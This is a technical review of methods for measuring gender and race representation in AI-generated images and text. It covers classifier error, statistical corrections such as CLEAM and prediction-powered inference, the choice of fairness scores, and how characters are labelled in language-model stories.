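Some generated images can't be labelled by gender because they don't clearly show one person. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, generated 6,000 pictures with prompts like "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Two annotators couldn't determine a gender in 12.5 percent of them, including pictures that showed nobody, several people, or a person from behind.

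The failure rate depends heavily on the prompt. Wei and colleagues' face detector failed on at most 2 percent of each generator's pictures of a neutral person, but on 29 percent of Wan2.1's pictures of a fearful person. Several generators tended to draw frightened people with their hands over their faces. The researchers replaced the pictures on which the detector failed until they had 1,000 usable faces for each prompt. This keeps the samples equal in size but has the same weakness as retrying refused prompts. If the women in the pictures cover their faces more often than the men do, the final sample will contain too few women.

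The same detector also rejects most cartoons and paintings, so the shares that Wei and colleagues report apply to photographic styles. Lyu and colleagues put the words "one real person" in their prompts partly to avoid stick figures. Both choices are sensible for measuring faces, but people also ask for illustrations, and the demographic shares among a generator's cartoon doctors may differ from those among its photographic ones.

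When a picture shows several people, an evaluator can discard it, give it one label, or label each person. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* labels each person, using a detector to find the faces and FairFace to label them. Pooling the faces makes a picture of four people count four times as much as a portrait. Girrbach and colleagues label each person and then the whole image, which is "mixed" if it contains both men and women. When CLIP is applied to a whole picture, it gives one label for everyone in it. Gaintseva and colleagues seem to have used it this way on scenes such as a CEO and a nurse in a meeting, where "male" or "female" can't describe both people.

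An "unclear" option prevents some bad guesses but makes the remaining pictures less representative. GPT-4o answered "uncertain" on race for about a fifth of the roughly 1,600 pictures from each generator, and Gaintseva and colleagues dropped those pictures from the comparison. If the people in them were mostly of mixed ancestry, the comparison would underrepresent that group. Classifiers and human annotators also differ on when a picture is unclear. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier sometimes used cues such as clothing to assign a gender to someone who was mostly hidden, where annotators chose "unclear". On race, the classifier was more cautious than the annotators.

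Most gender classifiers use only the labels "male" and "female", so a face that most people would find androgynous still gets one of them. The doubtful cases don't divide evenly between the two. In Doh and colleagues' tests, DeepFace almost never labelled a man as a woman, so nearly all its errors added to the count of men. Part of an apparent shortage of women can therefore be a shortage of women with conventionally feminine faces.

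### Why published accuracy figures differ

Researchers have published very different accuracy figures for the same programs. The table shows how often three common labellers got gender right.

| Study and pictures | Correct label taken from | FairFace | CLIP | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* | prompt | 99.7% | 99.9% | 92.7% |
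| Doh and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | prompt | women 96.8%, men 98.9% | not tested | women 51.1%, men 99.6% |
| Doh and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | prompt | women 99.8%, men 100% | not tested | women 76.5%, men 100% |
| Lyu and colleagues | two annotators | women 88.3%, men 98.7% | women 90.2%, men 97.5% | not tested |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | two annotators | not tested | 97–100% | not tested |

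The figures in the first row come from a test that favours the classifiers, because it was unlikely to include ambiguous people or failed pictures. The researchers asked two recent generators for groups in which everyone had the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept only the pictures in which a detector found the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces, and treated the race and gender in the prompt as the correct labels.

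Both studies took the prompt as the truth, so that doesn't explain why DeepFace scored 92.7 percent there and 51.1 percent in Doh and colleagues' study. Much of the gap is because the 92.7 percent is an average over both genders, while the 51.1 percent is for women only. In Doh and colleagues' study, DeepFace was right about nearly all the men, so its average over both genders was about 75 percent on the Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures and about 88 percent on the newer 3.5 pictures. The small difference between 88 and 92.7 percent could come from the choice of pictures or how each team cropped the faces. The 92.7 percent may also average over a gender gap. If half the faces were women's and all the errors were on women, DeepFace correctly labelled only 85 percent of the women.

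The effect of naming a group in the prompt is easier to see with FairFace. When Doh and colleagues' prompts asked for a woman without describing her further, FairFace recognised at least 96.8 percent of the women. It recognised 88.3 percent of the women in Lyu and colleagues' pictures, where the prompts asked for a lawyer or a cleaner and annotators decided the gender afterwards. Part of the drop may have other causes. The generators differed, and adding negative words to Doh and colleagues' prompts for a woman lowered FairFace's figure to as little as 88.7 percent. But audits use prompts like Lyu and colleagues', so their figure is the better guide to how FairFace performs in practice.

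For race, the contrast is sharper. The study of group pictures found FairFace 95.7 percent accurate, CLIP 95.3 percent and DeepFace 87.7 percent, while in Gaintseva and colleagues' pictures CLIP agreed with people only about half the time. There are several likely reasons:

- The group pictures came from prompts that named a race. Gaintseva and colleagues' neutral prompts named only a profession.
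- CLIP had four racial captions to choose from in one study and five in the other. The fifth was Latino, a label it often gave to White people.
- One team showed CLIP cropped faces. The other used captions that included the profession, such as "a photo of a White nurse", which fits a method that labels whole pictures.

Neither team varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The study of group pictures also reports that the three classifiers agreed closely, but this is weak reassurance because they all worked on the same easy faces.

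### Seven tools on the same pictures

Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of tools for detecting gender bias. They generated 20 pictures with each of three image generators for each of 100 prompts about professions, personalities, activities, objects and places. Two annotators labelled all 6,000 pictures. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.86, was lower than the near-perfect figures above, probably because they also had to decide which pictures were usable. The annotators labelled 64 percent of the pictures male and 24 percent female.

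The researchers scored each generator by dividing the difference between the numbers of men and women by the total for each prompt, then averaging over the prompts. Zero means an even split for every prompt, and one means that each prompt produced only men or only women. By the human labels, SDXL scored 0.752, Stable Diffusion 3 0.730, and Dreamlike Photoreal 0.631. The last column of the table shows how far each tool's score for Dreamlike was from the true score.

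| Tool | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Usable pictures kept | Unusable pictures removed | Error in Dreamlike's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90% | 97% | 100% | 0% | −5% |
| CLIP-Prob | 94% | 100% | 19% | 98% | +27% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 37% | 96% | 66% | 45% | +14% |
| BLIP-2 | 88% | 99% | 64% | 38% | +5% |
| Face++ | 77% | 98% | 98% | 71% | −6% |
| MiVOLO | 81% | 99% | 99% | 15% | −3% |
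| FairFace | 88% | 99% | 98% | 72% | −6% |

Every tool did worse on women than on men. CLIP-Prob was the most accurate labeller but produced the least accurate bias score. This version of CLIP discards any picture whose gender it can't assign with at least 90 percent confidence. It discarded four fifths of the usable pictures, leaving three or four per prompt. Three pictures can't split evenly, so a prompt with a true 50–50 split would score 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.19 for the 17 or 18 usable pictures the annotators had. Chance therefore probably explains part of the 27 percent overestimate. The error was large enough to make Dreamlike, the least biased of the three models, look more biased than Stable Diffusion 3.

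MiVOLO, a program that estimates age and gender, came closest to the true scores overall but was much less accurate for individual prompts. For Dreamlike, its estimate of the share of men in each prompt's images was off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 for FairFace. MiVOLO's errors evidently cancelled out across prompts, so its overall accuracy does not make it reliable for a single prompt, such as one for nurses.

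Lyu and colleagues built their own tool, CLIP-Enhance, from the parts that had worked. It uses a face detector to discard pictures without a clear face, and a second program to discard those in which another person is more than half as large as the main one. It then crops each remaining picture to the main person, and CLIP assigns the gender. Its bias scores were within 1.3 percent of the true ones for all three generators, and it recognised 92 percent of the women. The researchers designed it after studying the other tools' failures on these same pictures, so it may outperform them by less on new ones. Splitting the work still makes sense, because different programs are good at finding a usable face and at judging its gender.

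### Objections to labelling gender and race by appearance

Many people object to any software that infers gender or race from a face. Gender identity isn't visible, and a program that sorts everyone into "male" and "female" will mislabel some transgender people and has no category for non-binary people. Race is a social category whose boundaries vary between countries and periods, but a program that infers it from a face makes it look like a physical fact with a fixed set of values, which the programmer chose.

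Wei and colleagues give the usual reply for gender, that the label describes a depiction, not a person. They likewise treat their four racial categories as a measuring device. This answers the complaint about wronging the person in the picture, but does less to answer the complaint about what the labels teach. If a classifier recognises women mainly when they are smiling and well groomed, a developer who adjusts a generator until the classifier reports 50 percent women may reach that figure by making every woman smile and wear makeup. Checking a sample by eye would catch this only if the annotators don't rely on the same cues.

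A program that labels generated faces also works just as well on photographs of real people, and their governments or employers may want to use it to sort them. Girrbach and colleagues assigned labels to almost 200 million people in web images. They call the practice ethically fraught, draw no conclusions about individuals, and require anyone who wants the labels to apply and acknowledge the risks. The application requirement is a modest safeguard, because others can build similar classifiers from public models.

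Using these labels, the researchers found that men, and people who look Black or Middle Eastern, appear with crime-related content in the collection more often than expected. They could also predict 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion from how often each gender appeared alongside particular words in the training data. Without labels, no one could establish either fact or show that a generator leaves a group out. This seems to me a good reason to count perceived groups in generated pictures, where no real person receives a label, but a weaker reason to label millions of real people who never agreed to it.

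Some methods avoid labelling individuals. Doh and colleagues generated one set of faces with the word "attractive" and another with "unattractive", then measured which set the neutral faces resembled more, without judging whether any particular face was attractive. They made the comparison using lists of numbers that describe each picture. An evaluator could compare pictures of "a doctor" with pictures of "a woman doctor" and "a man doctor" in the same way. This gives a distance instead of a group share, so it can show that the pictures of doctors lean male but not that 70 percent of them show men. The evaluator also still has to name the groups in the prompts, and the programs that produce the numbers may be biased.

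Another option is to ask people which images look more diverse, without having them name anyone's race or gender. In the study of group pictures, 65 raters saw pairs of images and chose the one with the more diverse people. They agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. But these comparisons don't show whether either picture comes close to equal shares, and different raters may have had age, race or clothing in mind.

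## Correcting the count and computing a score

An evaluator who knows how often a labeller is wrong about each group can calculate the true shares from the measured ones. Teo and colleagues applied this idea to image generators in a method called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). The evaluator can then compute a score that measures how far the corrected shares are from the target.

### The correction for two groups

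Let $p$ be the true share of women in a model's output. The labeller recognises a woman with probability $\alpha_0$ and a man with probability $\alpha_1$. The share of pictures it labels "female" is then, on average,

$$m = p\,\alpha_0 + (1-p)(1-\alpha_1).$$

The first term is the women it labels correctly, and the second is the men it mistakes for women. Solving for $p$ gives CLEAM's point estimate:

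$$p = \frac{m-(1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1}.$$

Teo and colleagues tried this on portraits from a GAN called StyleGAN2. Their classifier, ResNet-18, recognised 94.7 percent of women and 98.3 percent of men, and labelled 61.0 percent of the portraits female. The corrected share is

$$\frac{0.610-0.017}{0.947+0.983-1}=\frac{0.593}{0.930}=0.638.$$

People who labelled the portraits by hand counted 64.2 percent women, so the correction removed most of the error.

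The same classifier would measure 48.2 percent women in the output of a perfectly balanced model, because it mistakes women for men more often than the reverse. Its count is correct only when the true share of women is about 24 percent, where the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the error in a count. Teo and colleagues used two classifiers that were both about 88 percent accurate at recognising black hair. In StyleGAN2's portraits, 64.3 percent of the people had black hair, but one classifier counted 59.9 percent and the other 56.6 percent. The second missed more of the black-haired people, who were the larger group.

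CLEAM also provides an interval. The evaluator labels several batches of pictures, calculates the mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $s_m$ of the measured shares across $b$ batches, and puts both ends of

$$\bar m \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_m}{\sqrt{b}}$$

through the same formula. With 30 batches of 400 portraits, the measured interval of 60.2 to 61.8 percent becomes 62.9 to 64.6 percent, which contains the hand-labelled share.

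The formula is much older than CLEAM. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls it "adjusted classify and count" and uses it to estimate a group's share among people who haven't disclosed their membership. The paper also tests related methods, some of which add up a classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. It finds that a method can estimate a group's share well without being good at labelling individuals, which is useful when labelling individuals would invade their privacy.

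### How much difference it makes

To test CLEAM, Teo and colleagues needed generated portraits with trustworthy labels, so they paid Mechanical Turk workers to label about 9,000 from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, for gender and black hair. Four classifiers then labelled random batches of the same portraits.

Without correction, the measured shares were off by 4.98 to 17.13 percent of the true share. The smallest of these errors, from the ResNet-18 example, equals 3.2 percentage points. After correction, no error was larger than 1.83 percent. The method also worked on sets of real photographs with known shares. When 90 percent of the people in a set were young, a classifier that often missed young people labeled only 69 percent of them as young, and the correction raised the estimate to about 90 percent.

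The intervals are less reliable than the point estimates. Across 16 combinations of GAN, attribute and classifier, none of the uncorrected intervals contained the hand-labelled share, and 11 of the corrected ones did. In 16 cases, 95 percent intervals should miss about once, but the corrected ones missed five times. Although the 16 cases aren't independent, the intervals are probably too narrow.

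One likely reason is that CLEAM treats the two accuracies as exactly known. If an evaluator had measured ResNet-18's accuracies on only 200 women and 200 men, the uncertainty in those accuracies would widen the margin around 63.8 percent from about 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study that used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, shows how to include this uncertainty. Its researchers resampled their data 10,000 times, drew new values for the classifier's accuracies each time, and took the middle 95 percent of the corrected results.

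Teo and colleagues also compared their method with an existing one, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which reduced the 4.98 percent error only to 3.38 percent. This is puzzling because BBSE, in its original form, solves the same equations as their method, so it should give the same shares if it uses the same error rates. The difference probably comes from how they adapted BBSE.

### What the errors mean for published improvements

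Teo and colleagues point out that measurement errors this large cast doubt on some earlier results. Importance weighting, a training method from Choi and colleagues, gives more weight to pictures from underrepresented groups. Teo and colleagues calculate that its reported improvement for gender was 2.35 percent. Two later methods, one of them their own, improved on importance weighting by 0.32 and 0.75 percent. All three figures are smaller than the smallest measurement error in their tests.

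But an error in each count matters less when an evaluator compares two models. If the labeller is equally accurate on both, the measured difference is

$$m_A-m_B=(\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1)(p_A-p_B).$$

With ResNet-18, that is 93 percent of the true difference. The labeller shifts both counts in the same direction, so most of the error cancels out.

A re-test of importance weighting supports this. Teo and colleagues trained one GAN with it and one without, and measured 68.0 percent women with weighting and 72.7 percent without. The corrected shares were 69.0 and 73.8 percent. Both models were more skewed than they had seemed, but the improvement from weighting barely changed, from 4.7 to 4.8 percentage points, and the two models' intervals didn't overlap. For black hair, the correction increased the improvement from 1.3 to 1.8 points.

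A more basic problem is that the 0.32 percent improvement could be due to chance. It corresponds to a change of about 0.14 percentage points in the share of women, but sampling error alone gives the difference a margin of about 1.4 points, even with 10,000 pictures from each model.

Labelling errors can still reverse a ranking when both models are close to an even split. If one model shows 50 percent women and another 52 percent, ResNet-18 will measure about 48.2 and 50.1 percent, so the second model will wrongly appear more balanced.

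### Several groups

With more than two groups, the evaluator needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the labeller gives each label to members of each group. Write $\alpha_{i|j}$ for the probability that it gives label $i$ to someone from group $j$. If $p_j$ is the true share of group $j$, the share of pictures that get label $i$ is, on average,

$$m_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i|j}\,p_j.$$

This gives one equation per label, and the evaluator solves the equations together to find the true shares. In an invented example, the people shown are 80 percent White, 10 percent Latino and 10 percent Asian.

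| Label given | White people | Latino people | Asian people | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 25% | 2% | 74.7% |
| Latino | 8% | 65% | 8% | 13.7% |
| Asian | 2% | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |

The labeller misses a third of the Latino people but still overstates their share. It mislabels only 8 percent of the White people as Latino, but there are so many White people that they make up nearly half of everyone labelled Latino. Solving the equations recovers the true shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent.

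Teo and colleagues describe this extension but tested only attributes with two values, because they lacked suitable labelled data. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025), a study of search rankings, suggests the same kind of adjustment for estimating the ethnic mix of job candidates.

The equations become unstable when the labeller labels two groups in almost the same way. Suppose it labels 60 percent of Latino people and 40 percent of Middle Eastern people "Latino". If these are the only two groups, the correction divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes an error of five points in the corrected share. Merging such groups, as Wei and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

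### When the correction fails

$\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$ is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses at random. Because the correction divides by $J$, it magnifies every other error when the labeller is weak. It can also produce impossible results. If ResNet-18 labelled 1 percent of a model's portraits female, the corrected share would be negative, because the classifier mislabels 1.7 percent of men as female. The usual remedy is to report zero.

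The correction also depends on the classifier's accuracies holding for the pictures being counted. Teo and colleagues measured theirs on photographs and found that accuracies on GAN portraits were within about two percentage points. This was a favourable test, because the GANs had learned from the same collection of celebrity portraits that the researchers used to train and check the classifiers. A general image generator produces far more varied pictures. Wei and colleagues checked FairFace on 4,000 generated faces for each emotion in their audit, and it recognised at least 97 percent of each gender for every emotion. This check is more convincing than one on photographs, although it assumed that each face matched the gender named in the prompt.

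Some audits check very few of the classifier's labels. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), DeepFace labelled 8,100 images, 76.4 percent of them as male. One of the researchers checked 50 of the images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The researchers acknowledge that the check was small, but argue that the classifier's errors would have to be implausibly large to explain such a skew.

DeepFace made errors that large in Doh and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it missed almost half of the women. With the accuracies from that test, a measured share of 23.6 percent women corrects to 46 percent. But with those accuracies, DeepFace would have agreed with the reviewer on only about 39 of the 50 images, so the result of the small check makes this explanation very unlikely. The check can't rule out smaller errors. With the accuracies that Doh and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion 3.5,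 the corrected share is 31 percent, and about 46 of the 50 labels should match the reviewer's. The skew towards men is probably real but may be smaller than reported.

Using one set of accuracies for several models is especially risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied this problem for language models that judge other models' answers. In a simulation where $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared accuracies gave a result further from the truth than not correcting at all. In a test on biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 when marking one model and 0.38 when marking the other. Fiedler also found a case where the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

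The same reversal could happen with images. Suppose Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed 50 percent women and version 3.5 showed 45 percent. Given its accuracies on each, DeepFace would measure about 26 and 34 percent. If an evaluator corrected both figures with the accuracies for version 2.1, the results would be 50 and 67 percent, and version 3.5 would wrongly appear to show many more women. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing any accuracies, which reduces the labour that sharing saves.

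### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

A newer approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't require the labelling program's accuracies. The program labels a large set of pictures, then people and the program both label a small random sample of pictures from the same model. The difference between their counts on the small sample shows how far off the program is.

Let $m$ be the program's share of women in the large set, $m_h$ its share in the small sample, and $h$ the share that people find in the small sample. The estimate is

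$$\hat p = h+\lambda\,(m-m_h).$$

In the original method, $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose the program labels 61 percent of the large set female and 60 percent of the small sample, while people label 63 percent of the small sample female. The estimate is then $63+(61-60)=64$ percent. A tuned version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is correct on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the program is biased.

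*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, compared it with using a program's predictions without correction. In every application tested, the interval from the uncorrected predictions did not contain the true value.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples, PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula when both use the same human-labelled sample. Their variance formulas also show when the difference matters. The table applies those formulas to 10,000 automatically labelled pictures and 500 that people have also labelled. The first column uses ResNet-18's accuracies and a 63.8 percent share of women. The second uses DeepFace's accuracies on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an even split.

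| Method | 95% margin with ResNet-18 | 95% margin with DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.1 points | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | ±2.0 points | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points | ±3.6 points |

With the good classifier, all three methods of combining labels halve the margin of error. Matching PPI with human labels alone would take about 2,300 of them. With the weak classifier, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the 500 human labels alone, so the evaluator would do better to discard DeepFace's labels than to correct them this way. PPI is still slightly more precise than the human labels alone.

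PPI requires human labels for the tested model's own outputs, which the older Rogan–Gladen formula can sometimes do without. An evaluator who wants a separate figure for each prompt also needs a labeled sample from each prompt. For evaluators who can't meet these requirements, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to divide the human labels between the two groups so that the Rogan–Gladen interval is as short as possible. In the StyleGAN2 example, the evaluator should check about three pictures of women for every picture of a man, because the accuracy on women is less certain and affects more of the pictures.

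*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many human labels a PPI study needs. According to the paper, researchers who treat automatic labels as correct will plan samples that are too small.

These methods bring the count closer to what the annotators would have found if they had labelled everything, but they can't make the human labels more reliable. Annotators often disagree about race, so the corrected shares for race depend on whom the evaluator hired.

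Some current benchmarks still count automatic labels directly. *BiasIG* (2026) uses a model trained to recognise sex, race and age, retries any picture the model can't label, and discards the picture if repeated attempts fail. It calculates its bias scores from the distribution of the remaining labels. The researchers checked the model's labels against those of human experts, and such a check could also supply the error rates for a correction.

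### Choosing a score

With two groups, a single share describes the result completely, but with more groups researchers usually summarise the distance from the target in one number. Here, $\pi_a$ is the share of group $a$ and $t_a$ is its target share. The table gives four common scores, where lower is better, for two invented models with five groups and a target of 20 percent for each group. Model A's shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, and Model B's are 30, 30, 30, 10 and 0 percent.

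| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | $\max_a \pi_a-\min_a \pi_a$ | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum_a\lvert\pi_a-t_a\rvert$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| L2 discrepancy | $\sqrt{\sum_a(\pi_a-t_a)^2}$ | 0.292 | 0.283 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_a \pi_a\ln(\pi_a/t_a)$ | 0.217 | 0.296 |

Model B never shows one of the groups, yet it does better on two of the scores and ties on a third.

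Vérine and colleagues compare the largest gap with the tolerance in their definition of equal shares. This gap leaves out every group between the largest and the smallest.

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret. It is the fraction of pictures that would have to show someone from a different group to reach the target. For both models, that fraction is 30 in every 100. Wei and colleagues use total variation to compare generated faces with the world's population.

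Choi and colleagues defined the L2 discrepancy using the classifier's average probabilities, although later researchers often use counts of labels. Squaring makes one large deviation add more to the score than several small ones. Model A has one group 20 points above the target and another 15 points below. Model B also has one 20-point deviation, but its other four are 10 points each, so its total is slightly lower. A surplus of 20 points and a deficit of 20 points raise the score equally, even when the deficit means that a group has disappeared.

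KL divergence, which comes from information theory, is the only one of the four scores on which model A does better. *RepFair-GAN* (Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues, 2022) gives it as one way to measure distance from an even split, which the paper's fairness criterion requires to stay within a tolerance. But KL divergence doesn't reliably detect a missing group either, because a group with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. A model with shares of 25, 25, 25, 25 and 0 percent scores 0.223, which is better than the 0.239 for a model with shares of 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Swapping $\pi_a$ and $t_a$ in the formula catches every missing group by making the score infinite, but then two models that each leave out a group can't be compared.

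The same tolerance also allows different amounts of imbalance on different scores. One of Kenfack and colleagues' GANs produced a 60–40 split between two kinds of image after training on equal numbers of each. The total variation is 0.10, but the KL divergence is only 0.02, and a 55–45 split would lower the KL divergence to 0.005. A KL tolerance that looks strict may therefore permit a noticeable imbalance. Scores based on different lists of groups aren't directly comparable either, because a model that only ever shows one group has a total variation of 0.5 if there are two groups and 0.8 if there are five. Multi-group proportional representation extends the same kind of comparison to combinations of attributes, but it also reduces the result to one number.

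Labelling errors can distort a score more than the share it is calculated from. In the StyleGAN2 example, the measured share of women was only 5 percent too low, but the L2 discrepancy was 0.156 instead of 0.201, an underestimate of more than 22 percent. Evaluators should therefore correct the shares before calculating the score. They should also publish the shares, because readers can calculate any of these scores from them but can't recover five shares from one score.

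The correction is particularly important when a group is missing from a model's output. If a labeller mistakes 2 percent of everyone else for members of that group, model B will seem to show the group 2 percent of the time. Correcting with the confusion matrix brings this back to about zero only if the evaluator has measured that error rate accurately. If they checked 200 people from the other groups and happened to find only one mistake, the corrected share would be about 1.5 percent, and the group would still appear to be present.

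## Counting groups in generated text

A language model's story about a nurse may state the nurse's gender ("a male nurse"), imply it with a pronoun or a name, or leave it open. Pictures leave less open. If a nurse in a generated picture faces away from the viewer, the evaluator lacks a label that a clearer picture would have supplied. But if a story doesn't indicate the nurse's race, no label is missing, because a fictional character has no race beyond what the text provides. Evaluators of text therefore have to decide, before counting, how to treat characters whose gender or race isn't indicated.

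Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a nurse, and the nurse is "she" in 80 of them, "he" in 5, and neither in 15. Women are then 80 percent of all the nurses and 94 percent (80 of 85) of those with a stated gender. The 80 percent figure is right for a claim about what readers encounter. A claim about how often the model writes women when it states a gender needs the 94 percent figure, as does a comparison with workforce statistics, which record a gender for every nurse. If 90 percent of real nurses were women, an evaluator who used the 80 percent figure would conclude that the model shows too few women, although it wrote 16 women for every man and the real ratio would be 9 to 1.

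For race, the second figure can mislead. Writers in English often mention a character's race only when the character isn't White, and language models learn from their writing. Suppose 90 of the 100 stories don't mention race, 6 describe a Black nurse, 2 an Asian nurse and 2 a White one. Black nurses are then 60 percent of those with a stated race, but many readers would probably imagine a White nurse in most of the other 90 stories.

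### When silence hides a skew

Let $g$ be the fraction of texts that give the main character a gender, and $q$ the share of women among those. The gap between women's and men's shares of all the texts is

$$|\pi_{\text{women}} - \pi_{\text{men}}| = g\,|2q-1|.$$

A model can therefore move closer to equal shares just by mentioning gender less often. If it never mentions gender, both shares are zero and it meets the criterion exactly.

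Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, found a real case of this in stories about talking animals. They asked six models to continue a short opening in which a bear, cat or other animal says it must go somewhere. Across 23,800 stories, the models called the animal "it" or "they" or only repeated its name in 57.2 percent, made it masculine in 40.6 percent and made it feminine in 2.2 percent. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

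| Writer | Feminine, all stories | Masculine, all stories | Feminine, gendered stories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 1% |
| Human volunteers | 13.4% | 39.8% | 25% |

Claude has the highest share of feminine animal characters when all stories are counted, but OLMo has the highest when only gendered ones are counted. OLMo's masculine and feminine shares of all stories differ by only 8.3 percentage points, so it would pass a test of equal shares with a tolerance of 10 points, even though its masculine animals outnumber its feminine ones by more than three to one.

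Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording can erase feminine characters while appearing fair. The comparison with people gives this some support. In the version where the animal goes to a river, the only one the volunteers completed, 31.6 percent of the models' animals were masculine and 2.8 percent were feminine. That is about a fifth fewer masculine characters than the volunteers wrote, and about four fifths fewer feminine ones. However, the volunteers were mostly readers of a data-journalism site, and their instructions differed slightly from the models' prompt.

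### Pronouns and keywords

The simplest labeller is a rule that searches for words such as "she", "Mr" or "mother". It is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't identify whom a word refers to. A story about a female nurse may use "he" more often than "she" because her patient is a man. A keyword rule for race will label a nurse White because of her white coat. "They" may mean several people, one non-binary person, or one person whose gender the text leaves open.

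Coreference resolution, which links each pronoun to the character it stands for, solves part of the problem. Finkley and colleagues compared the labels from a program called FastCoref with their own on 200 stories. The program's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95. They also reviewed the stories that the program had labelled neutral, which matters because a missed "she" can lead a program to label a feminine story neutral.

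Neither method works on text without gendered pronouns. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) generated 9,600 narratives from prompts that stated the person's gender. In 15.9 percent of them, the person narrates in the first person and the text has no gendered pronouns.

### Names

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story and the main character's full name. A program then inferred the character's gender from how often real people with that first name are women. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 98.77 percent of 3,000 stories.

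Inferring gender from names leaves almost no characters unclassified, partly because the prompt requires a name. The researchers excluded a name only if its probability of being female was between 49 and 51 percent. A character whose name has a 55 percent probability of being female therefore counts fully as a woman, even if nothing else in the story indicates the character's gender.

Names are much weaker evidence of race, since Americans of different races share many of them. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, therefore divided each character among several groups. Their estimate of a group's share is

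$$\hat\pi_{\text{race}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{name}_i),$$

where the probabilities come mainly from the self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters. A character called Sarah counts as 0.749 of a White person, and one called John as 0.880. The voter file has no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated those from the names of people on Wikipedia.

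Fractional counting works well if a model names its characters the way real families name their children, but less well if it reuses a few names. A model that called half its characters Sarah and half John would score 81 percent White, the same as a model whose cast was 81 percent White. If the evaluator assigned each name its most common race, the score would be 100 percent. The five models that Shieh and colleagues tested in 2023 scored between 71 and 84 percent White and used Sarah and John heavily, so fractional counting may have made their casts look more varied than they would seem to readers.

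The study also shows why an evaluator has to specify which characters to count. In stories about school, Maria appeared 364 times as a star student who helps someone and 13,580 times as a struggling student who receives help. Latina characters would therefore seem common in a count of everyone in these stories but rare in a count of only the star students.

### Asking a model for the label

An evaluator can have the model fill in a form with fields for gender and ethnicity, then count the answers directly instead of reading text to infer them. But a form requires an answer, so it can't show how often the model would have left the attribute out. The shares of each group may also differ from those in stories, because stating a gender in a form is a different task from writing "she" in a story.

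Alternatively, a second language model can read the text and assign the label. Gadhia and colleagues used FLAN-T5, an older Google model, with the options "male", "female" and "none". On the narratives whose gender they had specified, it gave the right gender 90.5 percent of the time, the wrong one 5.5 percent, and "none" 4.0 percent. When it chose a gender, it was right about 94 percent of the time. If it is equally accurate for both genders, it will measure a true share of 90 percent women as 85 percent. The evaluator can correct this error with the same formula as for pictures.

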